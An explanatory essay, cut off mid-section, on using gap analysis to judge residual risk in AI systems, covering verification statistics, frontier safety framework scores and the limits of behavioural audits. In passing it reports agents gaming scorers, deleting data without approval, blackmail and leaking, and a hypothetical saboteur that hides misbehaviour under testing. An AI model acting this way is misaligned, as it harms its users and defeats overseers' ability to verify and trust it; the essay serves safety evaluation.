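# Gap analysis for judging residual risk in AI systems

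## What gap analysis compares and where it came from

Gap analysis compares what someone requires with what they can show they have. The shortfall is the gap. Companies, armed forces and security teams use gap analysis mainly for planning, by listing their gaps, ranking them and deciding which to close first. In safety work, a gap is also a sign that some risk remains, because the evidence supports a lower level of safety than the system must reach before people rely on it.

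Suppose a developer requires that its chatbot give dangerous instructions in no more than 1 of every 1,000 requests for them. Testers send 1,000 such requests and see no failures. At the usual 95 per cent confidence, the developer can conclude only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000, and only if the test requests resemble the ones users will send. The gap between the rate the developer requires and the rate it can demonstrate is therefore about 2 in 1,000, even though the testers saw no failures.

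Any gap analysis needs to state what must be true, state what the evidence supports, and infer what the difference implies. Most of the difficulty is in the inference.

### Basic terms

A requirement is a stated level of some safety property that the system must reach under stated conditions. Verification is checking, by testing, analysis or inspection, whether the system reaches that level. The verified level is the level that the evidence supports at a stated confidence. For the chatbot, this is 3 in 1,000, even though the testers observed zero. A gap is how far the verified level falls short of the requirement on a given date. The date matters because both can change.

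On this definition, a gap can mean either that the system is worse than it should be or that it is good enough but nobody has yet gathered the evidence to show it. About 3,000 clean tests instead of 1,000 would close the chatbot's gap without any change to the chatbot.

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm within some period with its impact, which is how large the harm would be. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure meant to reduce likelihood, impact or both, such as a filter on a model's answers, a monitoring team or a rule about who may use the system. Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. For example, a seat belt makes injury in a crash less likely and less severe, but some drivers who wear one still die. Since safeguards rarely bring risk to zero, someone has to decide the highest level of residual risk they will accept, which is called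 their risk tolerance.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Regulators in several industries, including transport, ask for one before they allow a system into service. The argument holds only for the use it describes, so a case for driving a car on roads does not cover driving it on rough ground. An unmet requirement leaves the argument incomplete. Meeting it helps, but the developer still has to explain why those requirements were the right ones.

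### The 1938 origin

Langford, Franck and colleagues (2007), in *Gap Analysis*, a study from the US Naval Postgraduate School, trace the first reference to gap analysis to a paper on crime and ambition by the sociologist Robert Merton. Merton (1938), in *Social Structure and Anomie*, never uses the term and offers no procedure for measuring a gap, but he does compare the goals that a culture holds up to its members with the legitimate means that the social structure gives them for reaching those goals. He regarded deviant behaviour as a symptom of dissociation between the two.

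Merton argued that neither poverty nor limited opportunity was enough to produce a conspicuously high crime rate. Crime rose, he said, where a society praised wealth as the goal for everybody but closed the approved routes to it for many. He used this to explain why poverty went with crime less closely in southeastern Europe than in the United States, even though people there seemed to have fewer chances to rise. Whether the same circumstances count as a shortfall depends on the standard they are compared with, and this applies to safety requirements as well as social ambition.

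Merton is better described as a forerunner of the idea than as the inventor of a method. Langford and colleagues list later adaptations of the idea to psychotic behaviour in the 1950s, biodiversity in the 1980s, personnel planning in 1989 and, more recently, competitive analysis and interest rates. They cite no works for these adaptations, so the list is better evidence that the idea spread than of how it spread.

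### The Pentagon's change of approach

Gap analysis became a formal procedure in the US Department of Defense. Until about 2000, the department set its requirements mainly by estimating what an adversary would have and working out what American forces would need in response. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes this threat-based model as focusing on specific adversaries and places, as in the scenario of two major theatre wars. In the late 1990s, the department added a form of gap analysis that compared assessments of future threats with current capability.

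The Department of Defense's *Quadrennial Defense Review Report* (2001) announced a shift to "capabilities-based" planning. Planners were to focus more on how an adversary might fight than on who the adversary would be or where the war would happen. The department reasoned that the country could be clear about trends but not about events. The report is dated 30 September 2001, but the department had largely finished it before the attacks of 11 September.

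Langford and colleagues give further reasons for the change. A threat-based plan depends on the threat being credible, which is always open to doubt, and its priorities depend on what others intend. Planning around new technology was flawed because there are few limits on what engineers can postulate, and development can take twenty years or longer.

In March 2002, Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld asked for a study of other ways to evaluate requirements. The result was the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS), which the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved on 24 June 2003, according to the Association of the United States Army's *A New Look at Requirements*.

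The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System* (2005), a revised instruction for the process, sets out how the comparison worked:

- Analysts identify the tasks that forces must perform to achieve military objectives, with the conditions and standards for each.
- They assess whether existing and programmed systems can deliver those capabilities across the full range of operating conditions. This yields a list of gaps, with priorities and the time frame in which each needs a solution.
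- They look for ways to close the gaps. Changes in doctrine, training or organisation that make better use of existing equipment come first, and a new equipment programme comes last.
- A separate group reviews the proposed solutions.

The instruction separates the need from the means of meeting it. For example, commanders may need to track moving targets. Aircraft with suitable sensors, a platform in space or a special operations team could each do that, with different persistence, accuracy and speed.

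In a memo of 20 August 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered JCIDS closed within 120 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. The Pentagon still uses gap analysis, though. The Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), in a copy dated 7 November, directs a senior military council to rank the main operational problems every year, together with the "associated capability gaps".

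### Current and target profiles in cybersecurity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2024), published a civilian version in its Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, which is for organisations of any size or sector. An organisation writes a Current Profile, which records the security outcomes it now achieves and how well, and a Target Profile, which records the outcomes it wants. The work has five steps: set the scope; gather information; write the profiles; analyse the gaps between the profiles and draw up an action plan; and carry out the plan and update the profiles.

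In a companion quick-start guide, NIST (2024) works through one invented entry on configuration management, which means controlling how an organisation sets up and changes its computers. The organisation has a written policy, but staff follow the change procedures inconsistently. The chief information officer has specified standard settings for the most common systems, but nobody enforces them consistently. The organisation rates itself 3 out of 5 and marks the item as high priority. It aims to apply the standard settings to every system before release, monitor continuously for unexpected changes, and have a named party approve or deny each change request.

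A manager could start work from that entry right away, but it doesn't show how often attackers will look for a badly configured machine or how much damage a successful break-in would do. NIST leaves likelihood and impact to a separate risk assessment, which can take place at any time and may lead the organisation to revise its profiles.

### Langford's four aims

For defence purchasing, Langford and colleagues set gap analysis four aims:

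1. Predict what is necessary for a postulated event.
2. Compare that need with what already exists.
3. Identify what must change or be added, and how much time and money this will take.
4. State the limits that future capabilities may still have.

The second aim is the comparison itself, and the other three are easy to neglect. The first aim ties every requirement to an imagined event. If the chatbot's developer pictures only users who ask for dangerous instructions openly, the requirement will be no use for judging the risk from users who disguise the request, and even a perfect score will give little reassurance. The third aim forces a choice between remedies. More testing and a better filter might both close the chatbot's gap, at different costs, but only the filter would make the chatbot safer.

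The fourth aim comes closest to residual risk. Langford and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to keep needs and limits in the best balance, so an honest analyst has to report what the improved system will still be unable to do. A completed action plan does not include that information unless someone deliberately adds it.

The aims of gap analysis are clearer than its method. In the same study, Langford and colleagues list several problems with gap analysis as the department practised it after several years of official use. These include which data to build on, which of those data bear on the future, and how to get analysts to carry out the procedure consistently.

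### Three uses of the name

People use "gap analysis" for at least three different exercises, and confusion between them can make a safety claim look stronger than it is.

In a compliance checklist, an assessor marks each item in a standard as met, partly met or unmet. The gap analysis in NIST's quick-start guide is similar, since the organisation compares its practices with published good practice and records the differences as possible improvements. However, NIST warns that the framework's outcomes "are not a checklist of actions to perform" and that their order and size do not indicate importance. The warning is sound, because a count of unmet items makes an organisation with ten trivial gaps look worse than one with a single fatal gap.

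The Pentagon's version compares capabilities, meaning whether forces can perform a task to a given standard. It accounts for operating conditions, which a checklist may not. But Langford and colleagues say that gap analysis is not meant to deal with "the most distant extremes or the rarest occurrences". That limitation is reasonable when deciding what to buy, but it is serious for safety because some of the worst harms are rare.

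Gap analysis here means estimating the risk from unmet safety requirements. The analyst starts with how far the verified level falls short of a safety requirement, then estimates what harm could follow, how likely it is and how bad it would be. AI has no single standard method for this. The name covers several related procedures that borrow from security, defence and safety engineering.

A list of gaps is only the start of such an estimate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list gap analysis and risk assessment separately in their process, and have analysts both identify the gaps and assess their risk. A planner can describe a capability gap without naming a particular enemy, which was much of the appeal of the 2001 change. But a risk estimate has to include the threat. In the risk equation that Langford and colleagues use, zero threat means zero risk, however vulnerable the system is.

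Two companies could deploy the chatbot with the same test results and the same gap of 2 in 1,000, yet face very different numbers of failures. Suppose one company's users make 100 dangerous requests a year and the other's make a million. At the verified level of 3 failures in 1,000, the first company should expect less than one failure a year and the second as many as 3,000. These figures don't measure harm, which also depends on what the instructions enable and what the people who receive them do.

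## Requirements, indicators and the size of a gap

The chatbot developer in the earlier example allowed no more than 1 failure in 1,000 dangerous requests. That limit is too vague to test against. The developer has not said whose requests count, in which languages, or which version of the chatbot has to meet it, so two teams of testers could reach opposite verdicts without either making a mistake.

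A usable requirement has five parts:

- a property, meaning the behaviour or failure to count, defined so that two testers would count the same events
- a level, meaning the most or the least of it that the responsible party will accept
- operating conditions, meaning the users, tasks, tools and attacks under which the level must hold
- a confidence, meaning how strong the evidence must be
- a date, meaning when the level must hold and for which version of the system

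A developer who leaves out the confidence level could run ten tests, see no failures and declare the limit met. Leaving out the date would let the developer rely on tests of a version no longer in use.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, illustrates system and safety requirements with examples from automated driving. A system requirement describes what the vehicle is meant to do, such as moving into the correct lane for an approaching turn. The matching safety requirement limits the harm the vehicle may cause while doing this, by forbidding it to cross a lane boundary if that would make any other road user travelling at a legal speed accelerate, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

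This safety requirement has a property, a level and one operating condition, the legal speed of the other road users. It lacks a confidence, a date and any allowance for breaches. Read literally, it permits no breaches at all, and no finite number of test drives can show that the vehicle will never breach it.

Khlaaf separates the two kinds of requirement because AI developers often treat a system as safe if it does what they intended. A car could pick the correct lane every time and still run a cyclist off the road. Safety engineers look for harm that a system can cause even when it meets its specification.

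### The operating domain

Operating conditions are the hardest of the five parts to state for a general-purpose AI model. Makers of self-driving cars call them the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly.

Khlaaf argues that developers of general models such as GPT-3 had not defined such a domain, and that the models had too many possible applications for anyone to assess their risk without one. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against stated airworthiness requirements, rather than a generic vehicle for every use.

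Her remedy is to assess risk separately for each intended use. The assessor describes the application, the people involved, the possible routes of harm or attack, the groups protected by discrimination law, and the assets at stake. For an AI coding agent, the assets might include a customer database, and one route to harm would be the agent's permission to run commands on the server that holds it.

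The argument is strongest for harms that depend on where people use a system. It is weaker for dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a nerve agent, which a model may reveal through a homework helper as easily as through a chemistry tool. For such knowledge, a developer can reasonably set a requirement for the model itself but must still specify which users and attacks the requirement covers.

A developer can also create a domain by restricting access. The chipmaker NVIDIA sorts its AI models into five risk levels, and *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) explains how a model can come down from the top level. NVIDIA would evaluate the model within a well-defined domain, then use technical controls to prevent its use outside that domain. A user agreement that forbids other uses would be weaker evidence, since people can ignore it.

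### Where the level comes from

The EU's AI Act sets the acceptable level of residual risk in words rather than numbers. Article 9 covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores credit. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must take measures such that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, "is judged to be acceptable". Both tests matter because fifty hazards could each be tolerable while their combined risk is not. Providers must first remove or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible. They must then add controls for the risks they cannot eliminate, and give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that use the system.

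The word "acceptable" gives a tester no level to compare a failure rate with. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the article through a principle from safety regulation called "as low as reasonably practicable". On this reading, a provider keeps reducing risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. He also notes that the Act sets no numerical thresholds for harms such as bias or loss of privacy, and leaves standards bodies and regulators to develop metrics over time. Until they do, a provider has to set its own level and defend it. If the principle applies, the provider will also have to tighten that level whenever a better safeguard becomes cheap.

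Companies set their own levels in frontier safety frameworks, the policies in which AI developers describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. xAI's threshold is more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion of damage from certain kinds of attack. A risk tolerance needs both a size of harm and an acceptable probability of that harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI does not say what probability of severe harm it would accept.

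Engineering standards come closest to providing a complete requirement. Engineers identify a hazard, decide how much risk is tolerable, and give the protective function a target called a safety integrity level. Khlaaf describes this level as a measure of the probability that the function fails when needed. Standards such as ISO 26262, for road vehicles, specify what engineers must do to claim a given level.

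For hardware, engineers can measure how often parts fail at random. Software failures come from design mistakes, so software teams instead use more rigorous development methods as the target gets stricter. Khlaaf sees two obstacles to doing the same for machine learning: developers struggle to set a tolerable risk for new and unpredictable failures, and many of the methods that give confidence in ordinary software do not transfer. A model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. An AI developer can set an engineering-style requirement, such as a maximum probability of failure on demand, but following the standard's methods will not be enough to show that the system meets it.

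### Indicators of danger and of safeguard strength

Once a requirement exists, someone has to choose what to measure. In a study done at the AI risk group SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues use two kinds of indicator from risk management. A key risk indicator is a measurable stand-in for the level of danger, such as a model's score on a hacking test. A key control indicator is a measurable stand-in for how well a safeguard works, such as the share of attacks a filter blocks.

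Each risk indicator is paired with a control indicator. If the risk indicator reaches a set threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching one. The developer should justify each pair with a model of how harm could happen, showing that the safeguard keeps residual risk within tolerance. If the safeguard cannot reach its threshold, the developer should pause development or deployment until it can.

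A single combined figure would hide how much a system's safety depends on its filter. A chatbot with little dangerous knowledge and a poor filter might give harmful answers to 1 request in 1,000, and so might a chatbot with a lot of dangerous knowledge and an excellent filter. Their gaps would look the same, but the second chatbot would be more dangerous if someone got around the filters.

Stelling and colleagues assessed the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which cover how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. They derived the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent, depending on how fully the framework addressed it. Overall scores ran from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted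 the best of the 12 companies' provisions for each criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

The criteria on indicators produced some of the weakest results:

| What the framework should contain | Result across the 12 companies |
|---|---|
| Numerical thresholds for danger | 8 scored 10% or below |
| Monitoring of outside risk factors, such as attackers' abilities | 10 scored 10% or below |
| Numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse | None scored above 10% |
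| Thresholds for measures against loss of control | 8 scored 0% |
| Justification that paired thresholds keep residual risk within tolerance | None scored above 50% |

Some companies described their requirements better than they quantified them. OpenAI scored 75 per cent for describing what its misuse safeguards should achieve: resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), detection of harmful use, and access limited to vetted users. But no company committed to a figure, such as jailbreaks succeeding in under 1 per cent of attempts. Without one, an outsider could test OpenAI's safeguards thoroughly and still be unable to calculate a gap from its framework.

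One of OpenAI's thresholds for danger is numerical. A model reaches it by letting the company achieve a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustain that pace for several months. Google DeepMind scored 50 per cent on numerical thresholds for security against model theft because it refers to a published scale of security levels from the research organisation RAND.

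Stelling and colleagues also found clauses that let a company measure itself against its competitors. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous capability without equivalent protection, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the overall risk. Under such a clause, a gap can close because the requirement has fallen. Anyone who tracks gaps over time should therefore record the requirement alongside the result.

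These scores measure written commitments, so a company with strong private practices would score badly if it wrote little about them. The researchers checked whether a threshold existed but not whether it was sensible, so a company that set its thresholds far too high could score well. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The study covers the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, and Anthropic released a new one in February 2026.

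### A ranking without a requirement

The opposite problem arises when testers publish good measurements but nobody has set a level to compare them with. In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published results on how often AI agents cheat, for instance by tampering with the program that scores their work. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8 per cent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8 per cent (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

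A buyer can rank the models from these figures but cannot find a gap until it decides how much cheating it will accept. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 per cent of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. If a buyer's limit is 5 per cent, the measured rate is within the limit, but the evidence supports only the claim that the rate is below 7.8 per cent, so the buyer has a gap of 2.8 percentage points. A buyer with a limit of 10 per cent has no gap for this model. A buyer with a limit of 1 run in 1,000 has a gap for every model on the list, since even the top-ranked one cheated at eight times that rate.

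Each of these buyers would also have to ask whether Gray Swan's scenarios resemble its own work. The models' ranking also depends on which property is tested. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads, although they cheated more often than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Pass/fail, ordinal and ratio scales

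The scale used to measure a gap determines how much can be learned from it. A pass/fail result is suitable for deciding whether to release a system, but it doesn't show how large the gap is. An agent that slightly exceeds a limit of 1 in 10,000 gets the same result as one that exceeds it by a factor of 1,000.

An ordinal scale ranks results without fixing the distance between them. The rating of 3 out of 5 in NIST's configuration example is ordinal. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, a public collection of user reports about AI agents, also uses an ordinal scale. Its four levels of harm include "minor", which means a recoverable loss, and "severe", which means irreversible or critical harm.

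A ratio scale, such as failure rate, has equal units and a true zero. An analyst can say that one gap is twice another, or that a new filter closed half of a gap, only when the gaps are measured on a ratio scale.

People often turn ordinal levels into numbers and average them, which assumes distances between levels that nobody has measured. If the four levels of harm are numbered 1 to 4, an agent that causes one negligible incident and one severe one averages 2.5. An agent that causes one minor incident and one significant one gets the same average, even though the first agent's owner may have suffered a permanent loss.

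The numbers assigned to the levels can even change which framework ranks higher. On the seven-level scale that Stelling and colleagues used, a framework that scored 0, 0 and 75 on three equally weighted criteria would average 25, ahead of one that scored 10, 25 and 25 and averaged 20. If the same levels were numbered from 0 to 6, the averages would be about 1.3 and 1.7, and the second framework would rank higher.

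The researchers chose their spacing to separate a barely mentioned topic from an absent one, but both the spacing and the weights are still judgements. With other numbers, the large difference between Anthropic's 34 per cent and Cohere's 8 per cent would probably remain, but Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI might disappear.

Multiplying ranks causes similar trouble. NVIDIA, one of the 12 companies, gives each hazard a risk score from 1 to 64, before and after it applies safeguards. Simkin and colleagues give the formula as:

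Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 for a very low probability to 4 for a high one. Each of the other factors takes a value of 0.5, 1 or 2, with higher values for hazards that last longer, start faster or are harder to detect or predict.

A very improbable hazard rated at the maximum on everything else scores 1 × 4 × 4 = 16, while a highly probable one that is intermittent, gradual, hard to detect and spread uniformly scores 4 × 1.5 × 2 = 12. But if each step up in frequency meant ten times as many events, the frequency values should be 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. The improbable hazard would still score 16, and the probable one would score 3,000.

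Simkin and colleagues accept that the exact score offers little insight and say relative levels are more useful. The reversal shows that the relative levels can be wrong too. The formula also has no term for how many people a hazard hurts.

In the template that accompanies the formula, the risk score for disinformation falls from 49 to 5 after three safeguards: blocking toxic prompts, limiting the rate of requests and adding an invisible watermark. No combination of the published values gives 49, because the possible scores jump from 48 to 64. A fall from 48 to 5 is possible, but only with large improvements. For example, blocking prompts could cut the frequency from the highest rank to the lowest, if rate limits also made a sudden hazard gradual and the watermark made a hidden hazard merely hard to detect. The template contains no test results to show that the safeguards have such effects.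 Stelling and colleagues called NVIDIA's scoring sophisticated but found no apparent link to scenarios of how harm would occur.

Analysts who have only ordinal scores can report the worst one, or show how many items fall at each level. Both methods remain valid under any renumbering that keeps the order. NVIDIA uses the worst score in its preliminary assessment, where a model's risk level is the highest of its levels for intended use, capabilities and autonomy.

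### Two requirements for a coding agent

Ratio scales can measure some important AI failures, including data destruction. According to Faisal, an agent in one of Gray Swan's tests was told to free up space in a shared store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Reward Hacking in the Wild labels 622 of its 3,607 incidents as destructive actions. The incident reports are unverified, and nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble, so the count does not give a failure rate.

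Consider an invented company that plans to let a coding agent work on its software. A destructive action is a command that deletes or overwrites data or code the company cannot easily restore. The company also installs an approval gate, a program that checks the agent's commands before they run and holds any destructive one until a person agrees to it. It sets two requirements:

| | The agent | The approval gate |
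|---|---|---|
| Property | Attempts at a destructive action that no person has approved | Share of those attempts that the gate stops |
| Level | At most 1 per 10,000 tasks | At least 95% |
| Operating conditions | Routine programming work on the company's own systems, with the agent's normal tools and permissions | The same |
| Confidence | 95% | 95% |
| Date | Day of release, for the version released | The same |

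The agent's limit is a threshold for a key risk indicator, and the gate's limit is a threshold for a key control indicator. An attempt counts against the agent even when the gate stops it, because otherwise a good gate could hide that the agent was getting worse.

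## What AI evaluations can and cannot verify

Suppose the company gives its coding agent 3,000 trial tasks and sees no unapproved attempt to destroy data. That is too few tasks to show that the agent meets the requirement of at most 1 such attempt per 10,000 tasks. An agent that made an attempt once in every 2,000 tasks on average, five times the limit, would still have about a 22 per cent chance of completing all 3,000 without one.

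### The rule of three

A verified level has to allow for luck. The usual method is to ask how bad the agent could be before a clean run became too unlikely to believe. If the agent fails with probability p on each task, and the result of one task has no influence on another, its chance of completing n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95 per cent confidence, testers find the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

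(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works well for more than about 30 trials. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, the upper bound on the agent's failure rate is 3/3,000, so the verified level is 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the limit.

The company could close this gap by running 30,000 tasks without a failure, or about 46,000 for 99 per cent confidence. If the agent failed once, the company could still close the gap, but it would need about 47,000 tasks because the 95 per cent bound would rise to about 4.7/n. It should also fix the number of tasks in advance, because testers who keep adding tasks until the result looks good give the agent extra chances to pass and can no longer claim 95 per cent confidence.

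A strict test will also turn away agents that meet the requirement:

| True failure rate | Chance of 3,000 clean tasks | Chance of 30,000 clean tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | Almost none |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | Almost none |
| 1 in 10,000 (the limit) | 74% | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 74% |

An agent whose failure rate only just meets the limit has a 5 per cent chance of completing 30,000 tasks without a failure. To have a good chance, it needs a failure rate about ten times lower than the limit.

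Drug companies face the same problem when no patient in a trial has a particular side effect. Regulators expect them to use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the risk, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. This limit can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. Similarly, the coding agent's true failure rate may be far below 1 in 1,000, so the verified level should be treated as an upper limit rather than a best guess.

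Testing the approval gate takes far fewer trials because its requirement is looser. Stopping all of about 60 destructive attempts would verify the required 95 per cent. However, an agent that just met its own limit would take around 600,000 tasks to produce 60 attempts, so testers will have to write the destructive commands themselves. The gate may detect these commands more easily than a real agent's.

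### When the trials differ from the work

As with the chatbot, the bound holds only if the trials resemble deployment. Suppose one real task in ten involves freeing up disk space, and the agent destroys something it shouldn't in 1 per cent of those tasks. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1 in 1,000. If the testers left disk clean-up out of the trials, they could run a million tasks without seeing the problem. The agent that deleted another team's file in Gray Swan's test was doing this kind of job.

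Repeating tasks can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. The company might reach 3,000 trials by running 300 different tasks ten times each. If the agent's failures depend mostly on the task, the repeats add little, and the evidence is closer to 300 trials, with a bound of 1 in 100. Similarly, the bound for one kind of work depends only on the trials that tested it. If only 300 of the 3,000 tasks involved a database, the verified level for database work is 1 in 100.

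Testers may also miss failures that occur during their tests. When a study reports no harmful events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. If the company's log checker detects only half of destructive attempts, the bound doubles to 2 in 1,000. Trials that each last ten minutes provide little evidence about an agent that will work unattended for a week, by which time it may have filled a disk or lost track of an instruction.

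The company can reduce these problems by sampling tasks from its own records, including the dull and awkward ones, and planting a few destructive commands to see whether the log checker finds them. It will still rely on the judgement that future work will look like past work, and the 95 per cent figure does not account for the chance that this judgement is wrong.

### The audit gap

Some laws and policies raise questions about properties that nobody can observe directly, such as whether a model has a hidden objective. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that current testing cannot answer those questions. It defines an "audit gap" as the difference between the access to a model needed to produce the evidence a rule requires and the access that independent verifiers have.

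They measure access on a five-level scale, adapted from work by Casper and colleagues:

| Level | What a verifier can examine |
|---|---|
| Behavioural | The model's outputs, through its normal interface |
| Outside-the-box | Documents as well, such as descriptions of the model's design and training data |
| Grey-box | Some of the model's internal workings, usually under a contract or inside a secure computing environment |
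| White-box | All of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its training data and its training process |
| State-embedded | Whatever a state body can obtain through its legal powers |

Seth and Sankarapu applied the scale to 21 laws, standards and policies. Seventeen are national or international, come from 13 jurisdictions and were introduced after their 2019 baseline. The other four are for comparison and include a vetoed California bill and the AI companies' own safety frameworks.

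They judged what level of access each instrument's accepted evidence assumes. For every instrument, they took verifiers' access to be the highest level routinely available to four evaluation groups (the UK AI Security Institute, METR, Apollo Research and FAR.AI) under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, excluding one-off arrangements. An instrument is green if verifiers have enough access, amber if a special access arrangement could close the gap, and red if the necessary access is not in use at scale.

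No instrument was rated fully green. Three were red: the AI Act's provisions on high-risk systems, California's SB-53 and the vetoed bill SB-1047. Sixteen were amber, and a United Nations resolution received no colour. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a governance questionnaire, was part green and part amber. Its tests cover properties such as bias and robustness against specified inputs, and outsiders can repeat them.

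Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the coding is partly subjective, since someone has to decide what access a verifier should be able to get in ordinary practice. They checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary legal text. When they recoded the five most debatable amber rows, they still found that no instrument was backed by enough access to verify every claim it covers, which was their main result.

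The colours don't always follow from the formal rule, though. Eight amber instruments assume only behavioural access, which the evaluators already have, so a plain comparison of levels would make them green. SB-53 accepts developers' transparency reports and incident disclosures, which require no access beyond behaviour and documents, but Seth and Sankarapu coded it red. They read it as implicitly assuming that developers can show the absence of dangerous properties, and they judged that behaviour and documents cannot show this. The inventory is therefore better evidence of what two researchers think verifiers can check than of how much access verifiers lack.

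Although the paper's title suggests a more sweeping view, they accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for claims that testers can break down into specific measurements, including limits on bias, robustness against stated inputs and narrow bounds on capability. Tests can also prove that a model has a capability, for example when it writes a working cyberattack. The coding agent's limit on destructive attempts is specific enough to measure, so a company can verify it with enough suitable trials, at least if the agent behaves the same way when it is not under test.

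Seth and Sankarapu use the term "fragile assurance" for claims that go further. A safety claim is fragile if an independent party cannot reproduce the check under comparable conditions, or if the evidence is of the wrong kind to support the claim. A fragile claim may still be true, but Seth and Sankarapu object that regulators and developers treat it as better supported than it is.

### The argument from hidden properties

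Seth and Sankarapu mainly argue that a model that conceals a property whenever someone tests it will produce the same test record as a model that never had the property. More testing of the same kind does not show which model produced the record.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the quality of the concealment matters. Before testing, the company thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that its agent is a saboteur, meaning one that would damage the company's software if it believed nobody was watching. In this example, an honest agent always passes the tests.

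If a saboteur would pass every test just as a safe agent would, 3,000 clean results give the company no reason to change its estimate of a 2 per cent chance of sabotage. If a saboteur would reveal itself in about one in 1,000 tests, it would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing all 3,000, and the company could lower its estimate to about 0.1 per cent.

The argument is therefore decisive against perfect concealment but weaker against partial concealment. How well current models can conceal their behaviour is a factual question. Seth and Sankarapu cite research by Lynch and colleagues in which models from several companies resorted to blackmail and leaked data when their goals conflicted with their instructions. Models in that research also distinguished tests from real deployment. But the models misbehaved during testing, so the research is better evidence that models can recognise a test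 than that they can reliably hide their behaviour during one.

The rule of three can fail simply because an agent behaves more carefully when it suspects a test. The trials then no longer resemble deployment, and the 3/n bound applies only to the agent's behaviour under test.

Some defenders of behavioural testing reply that it gives regulators usable probabilities, as it does for aircraft and medical devices, and that a well-argued safety case can cover the rest. Seth and Sankarapu agree about the measurable claims. But they answer that engineers in those industries understand better how their products fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the conditions the products will meet. Frontier AI has no comparable limits yet. This is a fair point about general-purpose models, but it applies less to an agent that one company uses for one kind of work behind a gate.

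### Stronger elicitation

Evaluators can search harder for hidden behaviour through elicitation, which means drawing out what a model can or will do, for example with better prompts, more tools or extra training. According to Seth and Sankarapu, OpenAI and Apollo Research found in stress tests that richer access to a model improved elicitation. They maintain that better elicitation still cannot verify that a property is absent, because a model might suppress it under the stronger tests too.

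Elicitation can help even if it rarely exposes a saboteur. In the sabotage example, a technique that made a saboteur slip once in 1,000 tests instead of never would make otherwise worthless test results useful. Evaluators don't know how often a saboteur would slip. They can estimate this by training a model to hide something and measuring how often their tests expose it, though a model that learned to hide without their help might do so differently.

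Developers sometimes admit this uncertainty. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) claimed that its model had weak deception capabilities on complex tasks, but added that "we lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities". When a developer lacks that confidence, a low test score is only an observed result, and the verified level is worse by an amount nobody has measured.

Seth and Sankarapu name results that would change their minds. One is that, over the next two or three years, evaluators routinely catch hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

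### Evidence from inside the model

If two models behave identically but differ internally, an evaluator could look inside. One tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to detect a concept such as deception. Seth and Sankarapu report that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues built probes that caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios, while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones.

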